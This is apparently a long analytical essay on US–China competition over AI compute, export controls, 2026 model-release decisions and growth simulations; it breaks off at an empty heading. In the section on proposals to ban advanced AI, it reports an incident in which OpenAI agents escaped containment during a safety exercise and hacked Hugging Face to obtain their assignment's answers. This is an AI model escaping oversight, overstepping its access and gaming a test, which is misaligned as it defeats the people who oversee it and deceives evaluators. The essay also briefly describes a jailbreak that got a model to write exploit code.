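Companies in the same country can usually buy the same chips, but governments control sales across borders. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China, which makes the rivalry between the two countries a rough test of whether control of hardware decides who leads in AI. Chinese developers have a small fraction of America's compute, yet their best models are only months behind. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which models competition between states, assumes that a nation's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity and leaves out improvements in training methods.

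### Points of control

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese factories cannot buy these machines, so Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has to use older manufacturing processes. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but according to Epoch AI, its first AI chip built this way will not arrive until 2030.

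High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would make its output about 99 times as large. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory, it would have about as much as Nvidia, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

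Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

China has often been able to get advanced chips despite export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that this was about a third of China's total compute, which would then be equivalent to around 2 million H100s. TSMC also made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that these were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. Together, these two sources could account for most of the compute China had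 at the end of 2025, so the controls have been less effective than their rules would suggest.

Energy is China's greatest strength in AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help the country narrow the gap with the US. Plentiful electricity lets a developer compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them, if manufacturers can make enough.

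### Each region's share of compute

Analysts usually compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure is convenient but crude, because peak speed ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, measured with both included, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

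| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Computing power of chips delivered | 72% | About 10% | – |
| Europe 2031, for 2026 | Power capacity of AI data centers | – | 11.5% | About 5% |
| Europe 2031, for 2026 | Computing power in H100-equivalents | – | About 5% | – |
| Europe 2031, projected for 2031 | Power capacity of AI data centers | Just under 70% | 15% | Just over 5% |

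Epoch AI derives national shares of computing power from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project, starts from data on chip ownership. Their figures for China's computing power differ by a factor of two, possibly because they treat smuggled chips differently. Both are better founded than older national shares, such as those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

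China's share of computing is smaller than its share of power because its hardware is less efficient. If it has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the computing, it gets about 40% as much computing per gigawatt as the rest of the world. A 15% share of power in 2031 would then give it about 7% of the computing, unless Chinese chips catch up in efficiency.

Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2031. Its figure for Europe, almost 21 gigawatts, is the total for announced data centers, though companies may not build them all. In a more ambitious version, Europe aims for 15% of the world total, or about 56 gigawatts, taken mostly from the American share. Europe 2031 argues that other countries would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

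These figures do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. A Russian news report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 amount is half of all the computing power located in China a year earlier.

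### The Horinger data center

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on each roof, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one of the three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for modern AI servers. The remaining four buildings could hold 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Reports suggest that racks in the area are about 76% full, which reduces the estimate to about 216 megawatts, or 170 megawatts for the three buildings already operating. They identified the operating buildings from water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades.

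To estimate the number of chips from power capacity, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs its chips about four months after selling them. They estimated that Horinger has about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, or about 12% at the top of the interval.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have computing power equivalent to 141,000 H100s by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. The site has enough land and electricity to be much larger, and an unconfirmed second phase could bring it to 50 buildings. Chip supply is more likely to limit its growth, since by August the site already accounted for an estimated 11% of all sales of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip at the time.

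Horinger alone is an imperfect guide to China's AI training capacity. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed it, but developers can train across several sites, and the largest Chinese training runs may take place abroad.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models appear to trail the best American ones by months, although Horinger's evidence alone might suggest years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models in early December on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed American models are still ahead. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine as the United States tightens its controls. Fogelson, Brown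 and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones within a year.

Many American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and attributed their choice to the models' low cost, easy customization and good performance. Companies that download these models can run them on American chips, so China's hardware shortage does not limit how widely the models spread.

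A developer with much less compute can be only a few months behind because effective compute grows so fast. Suppose a Chinese developer trains with a tenth of its American rival's compute, uses equally good methods, and, like its rival, increases its training compute 4.5-fold a year. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute grows 45-fold a year, and the Chinese developer reaches each level of capability about seven months after its rival. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, as an older estimate suggests, the lag is about eleven months.

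Parekh's figure of three to six months is shorter than either result, and he names several possible reasons. Chinese developers have trained on smuggled chips and on chips rented just outside China. They have also distilled the best American models by training their own on the outputs, which helps them catch up but not pull ahead. The scarcity of chips also gave them a strong reason to economize, and DeepSeek-V3's small training budget suggests they succeeded.

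The lag in months may also understate the gap in capability, because the same lag means a larger gap when progress speeds up. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, a model six months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long, and a model nine months behind can handle tasks less than a fifth as long.

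### Where the larger supply of compute still counts

If two developers have equally good models but one has ten times as much inference compute, that developer can run ten times as many agents or serve ten times as many customers. There is a similar gap in revenue between Chinese and American developers. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although their low prices and free downloads probably explain part of the gap.

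AI research may be where the difference matters most. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a country with a tenth of the research labor and a tenth of the experiment compute would make software progress at a tenth of the pace. So far, Chinese developers have been able to borrow from published papers and from the outputs of American models. If AI agents do most of the research and companies keep the results to themselves, Chinese developers will have less to borrow. Their small lag in recent years is therefore weak evidence about how far behind they would be during a period of software-only acceleration.

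### When compute controls delay a rival and when they preserve a gap

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer that spends more on compute every year will stay ahead of one whose budget never grows. Their answer depends on how people value performance, and the argument has five steps:

1. Better hardware and software reach everyone. The effective compute of the developer with the fixed budget therefore grows exponentially, though the leader's grows faster.
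2. More compute never makes a developer's best model worse, because the developer can keep using the old one.
3. If a measure of performance has a ceiling, both developers approach the same limit, and the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing.
4. If a measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute, which is extremely slow. Suppose effective compute grows 10-fold a year for one developer and 40-fold for the other. The base-10 logarithm rises by 1 a year for the follower and by 1.6 for the leader, so the gap on that scale widens every year. Taking the logarithm again turns the widening gap into a constant one.
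5. Limits on a rival's compute therefore only delay it where performance has a ceiling, and can preserve a lasting gap where it has none.

Both results can hold for the same pair of models. In the example below, both developers start with an 80% success rate on a fixed task. Their failure rates halve with each 90-fold increase in effective compute, a figure that Fogelson and colleagues derive from standard scaling laws. The time horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate.

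| Years | Follower's success rate | Leader's success rate | Gap in percentage points | Leader's horizon relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 88.7% | 2.7 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 90.2% | 93.6% | 3.4 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 96.6% | 98.8% | 2.2 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 | 8.5 times |

After ten years, a user who only needs this task done would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible would strongly prefer the leader's model. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger engine is no more useful for that purpose.

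The harm from some dangerous capabilities also levels off. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little harm, and controls on compute can only buy time to prepare. But the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no obvious limit. In competition, even a tiny lead matters when a contract goes to the best model.

The mathematics is sound, but governments rarely plan for the infinite long run. In the example, the gap in success rates grows for about two years and is still 2.2 points after five. If a government expects the decisive years of AI development to fall before 2032, a delay of that length may be as valuable as a permanent lead. Step 1 is also open to question because, as Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge, leading companies may keep their best methods secret. Secrecy would slow the follower, but the follower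 would still eventually catch up on measures with a ceiling. China is also spending more every year, so it should catch up faster than a developer on a fixed budget.

### American export controls in late 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, by considering export applications individually. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that 3 million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

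Actual sales were far smaller, partly because Beijing added its own import licenses. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August, and most of the 100,000 or so chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

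A new rule, in force since November 19, covers rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, about 1% of Horinger. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must count linked data centers together, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a license too, unless the chips are for an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements.

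If the government grants few licenses, the rule could cut Chinese companies off from much of the million H100-equivalents they rent, and Huawei could not replace them soon. But enforcement is uncertain. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to protect relations with Beijing. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so officials will have to judge what a large cluster is used for.

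Export controls also have a downside for the country that imposes them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists a protected home market among China's structural advantages, and every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies cannot buy is a possible sale for Huawei. This could strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s, though Epoch AI's estimates show little sign of this before 2028.

### China's draft controls

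On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, exempts technology that is already public, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

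The draft would have little effect on American users of today's Chinese models, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. It would matter more if Beijing later refused to license new releases. Those users would then fall further behind each month by about as much as the best models improved, unless American or European developers offered equally good open-weight models. Export controls on capability therefore work more slowly than chip controls in one respect, because existing models remain available, but they could take effect without any change in hardware supply.

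### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would disrupt chip supply far more than any export control. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modeled five paths for the dispute, from war to rapprochement, and estimated that a war between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. Such a war would also severely limit the supply of logic chips, which do the computing in everything from cars to AI data centers. Bloomberg Economics did not consider a war imminent.

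Losing access to chips would hurt China's economy more than America's. Epoch AI traced semiconductors through tables of what each industry buys from the others and found China's economy as a whole 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks. For AI chips alone, the United States may have more to lose, because its developers depend on new chips from Taiwan, while Huawei can make some in China. If Taiwan's supply stopped, existing data centers would keep running, so the United States would at first keep its roughly 72% share of compute, but its compute would almost stop growing. Even then, Huawei makes too few chips to close the gap quickly.

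RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives played through a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. They found that there was generally no good short-term response to the loss of chips. Factories elsewhere could eventually replace Taiwan's, but a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years to build. If a conflict in 2028 destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese plants and construction of replacements began only then, AI developers could be short of new chips until 2032 or 2033.

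## Cases in which safety or government decisions changed the course

In 2026, AI companies and the US government changed the course of AI development by deciding which models to release, what to leave out of training, and whether to keep a promise to pause. Unlike a war over Taiwan, which would slow development by cutting off the supply of chips, these decisions did not involve the chip supply. They are the most direct evidence so far on whether safety and governance shape AI development in their own right. Most affected model releases, and none limited data center construction.

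### Withholding Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Through a program named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

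The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, still went only to trusted partners, so hacking ability remained restricted after the model's other abilities became public.

Without the restriction, attackers would probably have been several months ahead of the usual pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. If OpenAI kept that lead over the trend, it would match Mythos Preview about four months later, in August. Epoch AI thinks a wide release would have forced companies to fix flaws much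 faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

Defenders made some use of the time. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. How much of the increase came from the model is unclear, because Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

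The restriction did not slow research at Anthropic. Staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. If AI progress comes to depend mainly on AI agents working inside the leading companies, limits on release will not cover the most important use of the models.

### The June order and GPT-5.6

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in a Lawfare essay that the United States had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organizations regained access to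 Mythos 5 on June 26, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The cause of the shutdown was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lawfare describes two incompatible accounts of how serious this was. In the government's account, the jailbreak came close to providing a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In Anthropic's account, the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. Anthropic reported that all eight weaker models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the shutdown prevented very little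 misuse, because the weaker models stayed available.

Without the order, Anthropic would probably have repaired the safeguard while Fable 5 remained available. Some effects have outlasted the shutdown. A new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and significant compute for testing them.

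Two weeks after the order, the government influenced a release before it happened. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, but at the government's request it began with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent. The broad release came on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports, so most customers waited 13 days. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release anyway, so the request may have caused only part of that delay.

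### Whether this amounts to licensing

The legal basis for such requests is weak. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order in June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

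Adam Conner, who works on technology policy, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the result is, in effect, a licensing system. He says that no single step created it, but that the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that refuses. He accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion about the executive order in June.

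The timing weakens the claim that the threat caused OpenAI to cooperate. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut off its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI might therefore have accepted some limits without the threat, though perhaps not such strict ones. The system's reach is also hard to judge from outside. Writing for Lawfare in October, Conner noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, 2026).

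### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it no longer contained the pledge and allowed more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview the same day.

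One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not met it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. On November 10, days after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the company wrote in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models rather than on observations. By then it was no longer bound by a promise to pause.

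The old policy might not have stopped training either. It required a pause only if Anthropic judged its own safeguards inadequate. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions before February 2026 and four more between April and July. Keeping the pledge would at least have forced Anthropic to explain publicly why it was continuing.

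This case is the clearest evidence that competition can override a voluntary safety commitment. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone. If they are right, safety decisions affect training mainly when they put a company at little competitive disadvantage, or when a government imposes them on every company at once.

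### Moonshot's training data

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made a decision of this kind that gave up relatively little capability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

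The 9.5-point drop doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If the length of task a model can handle is inversely proportional to its error rate, the filter halved that length. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that pace. By this rough calculation, the filter undid less than five months of progress.

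Unlike a developer that restricts a release, Moonshot can no longer withdraw its model or block suspicious requests, because it published the weights in November. However, every copy lacks the same material, although a determined user could train some of it back in.

### A freeze on data centers

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would also cover upgrades, and the later law would have to end it expressly. The bill has not become law.

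A freeze would affect training only after a delay, because existing data centers would still run and developers could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by taking chips from other uses. Companies could also build abroad. The bill is meant to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI protections, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data ...*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

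Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both campaigned against them. Conner describes anger at data centers as an expression of broader distrust of AI. Political limits on construction could therefore grow even if few voters worry about superintelligence, and they would slow AI as a side effect.

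### Proposals to ban or pause advanced AI

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, based on capability. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. The agency would monitor leading models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

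In his announcement, Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. Axios reported that support for the bill was unclear.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further work on the most advanced models. The nonprofits are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

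Better software cannot make a ban based on capability obsolete, but capability is hard to measure. Some current models might already qualify, depending on how a court interpreted "a broad range", and a regulator can test a model's abilities only after it has been built. Even then, assessing them can be hard. In the dispute over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic disagreed about what a handful of outputs from the finished model meant.

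### Compute as a means of regulation

Many proposals regulate AI by training compute because a regulator can calculate the FLOP of a training run before it starts. Few companies make the necessary chips, and a large run needs a data center that is hard to hide. Existing laws mostly use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A compute cap would go further than these laws and forbid runs above a set limit.

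Software progress weakens a cap on training compute every year. Suppose a government caps runs at 10²⁶ FLOP to prevent models as capable as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce with the methods of 2026. Once software is ten times as efficient, a run at the cap produces such a model. To hold capability at its 2026 level, the government would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. The table shows what this would require by 2029, assuming chips perform as they did when Meta trained Llama 3.1.

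| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Time until a capped run matches the forbidden one | Cap needed in 2029, in FLOP | H100s for a 60-day run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10²³ | 48 |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 8 × 10²⁰ | Fewer than 1 |

In 2026, a 60-day training run at the cap would take about 48,000 H100s and 80 megawatts, which inspectors could find. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the same run would take about 48 chips three years later, which would fit in a few server racks. Enforcement would then require control over ordinary computing equipment.

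The table probably overstates the problem. Some past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, so a cap would also slow software progress. The size of that effect depends on what the cap covers. A cap on single training runs leaves developers free to run more experiments and research agents, and to let finished models reason for longer.

A limit on all R&D compute would be harder to evade. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in this compute slows progress about sixfold. But inspectors would have to know how a company uses its chips as well as how many it has. It might be more practical to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens to those models.

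### Weeks of delay, or a power to stop releases

The three release decisions caused short delays. The time horizon currently doubles every 3.6 months, so readers can compare the delays with AI progress over the same period.

| Model | Who had to wait | Length | Growth of the time horizon in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The general public, until Fable 5 | 9 weeks | 49% |
| Fable 5 | All users | 19 days | 13% |
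| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | 13 days | 9% |

Research continued during these delays, so they mainly limited what customers could use. The government also has less influence over open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes them, and therefore the leading Chinese models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies. In his reading, these agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. On this evidence, governance changed a few release dates but not the direction of AI development.

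The other reading emphasizes how easily the government acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary because no formal testing or agreed threshold supported it. Yet a single letter removed a leading model from the market worldwide without affecting its chips, power or capital. An account based only on infrastructure would not have predicted this.

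The second reading better describes what a government can do. The June delay was short because the government chose to end it, so its length shows how long officials wanted a stop, not how long they could have maintained one. A much longer stop could have slowed research, because the order as worded covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A year-long ban could also have reduced the company's compute, since revenue from new models pays for chips.

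Foreign competition makes that power less useful to a country that uses it alone. Parekh estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones. If the US government kept new American models off the market for longer than that, the best model available to the public would probably be Chinese, and anyone might be able to download it.

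## Simulations that reach beyond 2030

An AI developer that earns less revenue can buy fewer chips for its next model, and such effects compound over ten or twenty years. A trend line leaves them out because it extends a growth rate without accounting for whether the causes of that growth will last.

A simulation starts with the current values of a few quantities, such as the stock of chips, applies rules to calculate their values a year later, and then repeats the step from the new values. If AI adds $1 trillion to world output and investors put a fifth of that into data centers, the next year starts with $200 billion more in computing equipment, which increases output further. Other rules slow growth, for example by raising equipment prices when demand surges. Modelers often have little evidence for their rules, so simulations are better at showing which assumptions matter than at predicting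 dates.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe a world economy run by an imaginary planner. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. A computer searches for the plan that gives people the most valuable consumption over their lifetimes, counting next year's consumption as worth 5% less than this year's. Three modules connect the planner's decisions to the economy:

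1. **Investment in compute.** Money buys chips and pays for research. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands too fast, and 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
2. **Automation of tasks.** Larger training runs let AI do more of the economy's tasks. Extra inference compute can partly replace training: by default, 100 times as much inference has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. Compute left over from training runs "digital workers".
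3. **Economic output.** Digital workers produce goods alongside people and machines. The planner invests part of the output in more chips and research, and the loop begins again.

The second module depends mainly on how much training compute full automation takes and how far below that level automation begins, an idea from Davidson's model. For example, if automation begins at 10²⁸ FLOP and is complete at 10³², each tenfold increase in between automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

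### Why growth accelerates so early

GATE's main result is extremely fast growth. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Compute would be enough to automate most tasks within two decades, while the economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) adds that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

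Many economists expect the tasks AI can't yet do to hold the economy back. Even if AI draws up a building's plans in seconds, builders still take months to put it up. In GATE, the strength of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is about 0.6 by default. Under the model's production formula, if AI supplies unlimited labor for a share f of tasks while the stock of ordinary capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f)^k. The exponent k depends on the elasticity and on whether displaced workers can move to other tasks.

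| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.6, workers move (k = 1.65) | Elasticity 0.6, workers cannot move (k = 1) | Elasticity 0.17, workers move (k = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times | 6 times |

With the default settings, automating 30% of tasks nearly doubles output, partly because everyone who did those tasks now works on the rest. If the automation took three years, it alone would raise output by about 22% a year. With the strongest bottleneck that GATE allows, shown in the last column, it would raise output by about 10% a year over the same period.

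Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model with three optional additions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot change jobs. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

### How far to trust GATE

The default run already fails to match investment in 2025. It puts the best level of AI investment that year at $25 trillion, about 60 times what the largest technology companies spent on all their capital projects. It also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They suggest the world may be investing too little, since workers earn around $50 trillion a year and full automation would be worth a large part of that. But accounting for investors' uncertainty and for the research value they don't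 capture lowers the first year's investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

A likely reason is that the planner is given too much information. In every run, even those where investors are uncertain, enough compute eventually automates every task, including physical work that would require robots. The results are therefore good evidence that bottlenecks alone may not prevent very fast growth if AI can learn to do nearly everything, but they are not evidence that AI can learn to do so. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls the outputs conditional forecasts and says they do not represent its own expectations.

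GATE also doesn't model power plants or grids. Its only energy limit is a cap on the heat released by computing, set at 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year. That is about 50,000 times the energy the world's AI data centers could use in a year at their end-of-2025 capacity, so electricity never limits the planner.

### Electricity demand in 2050

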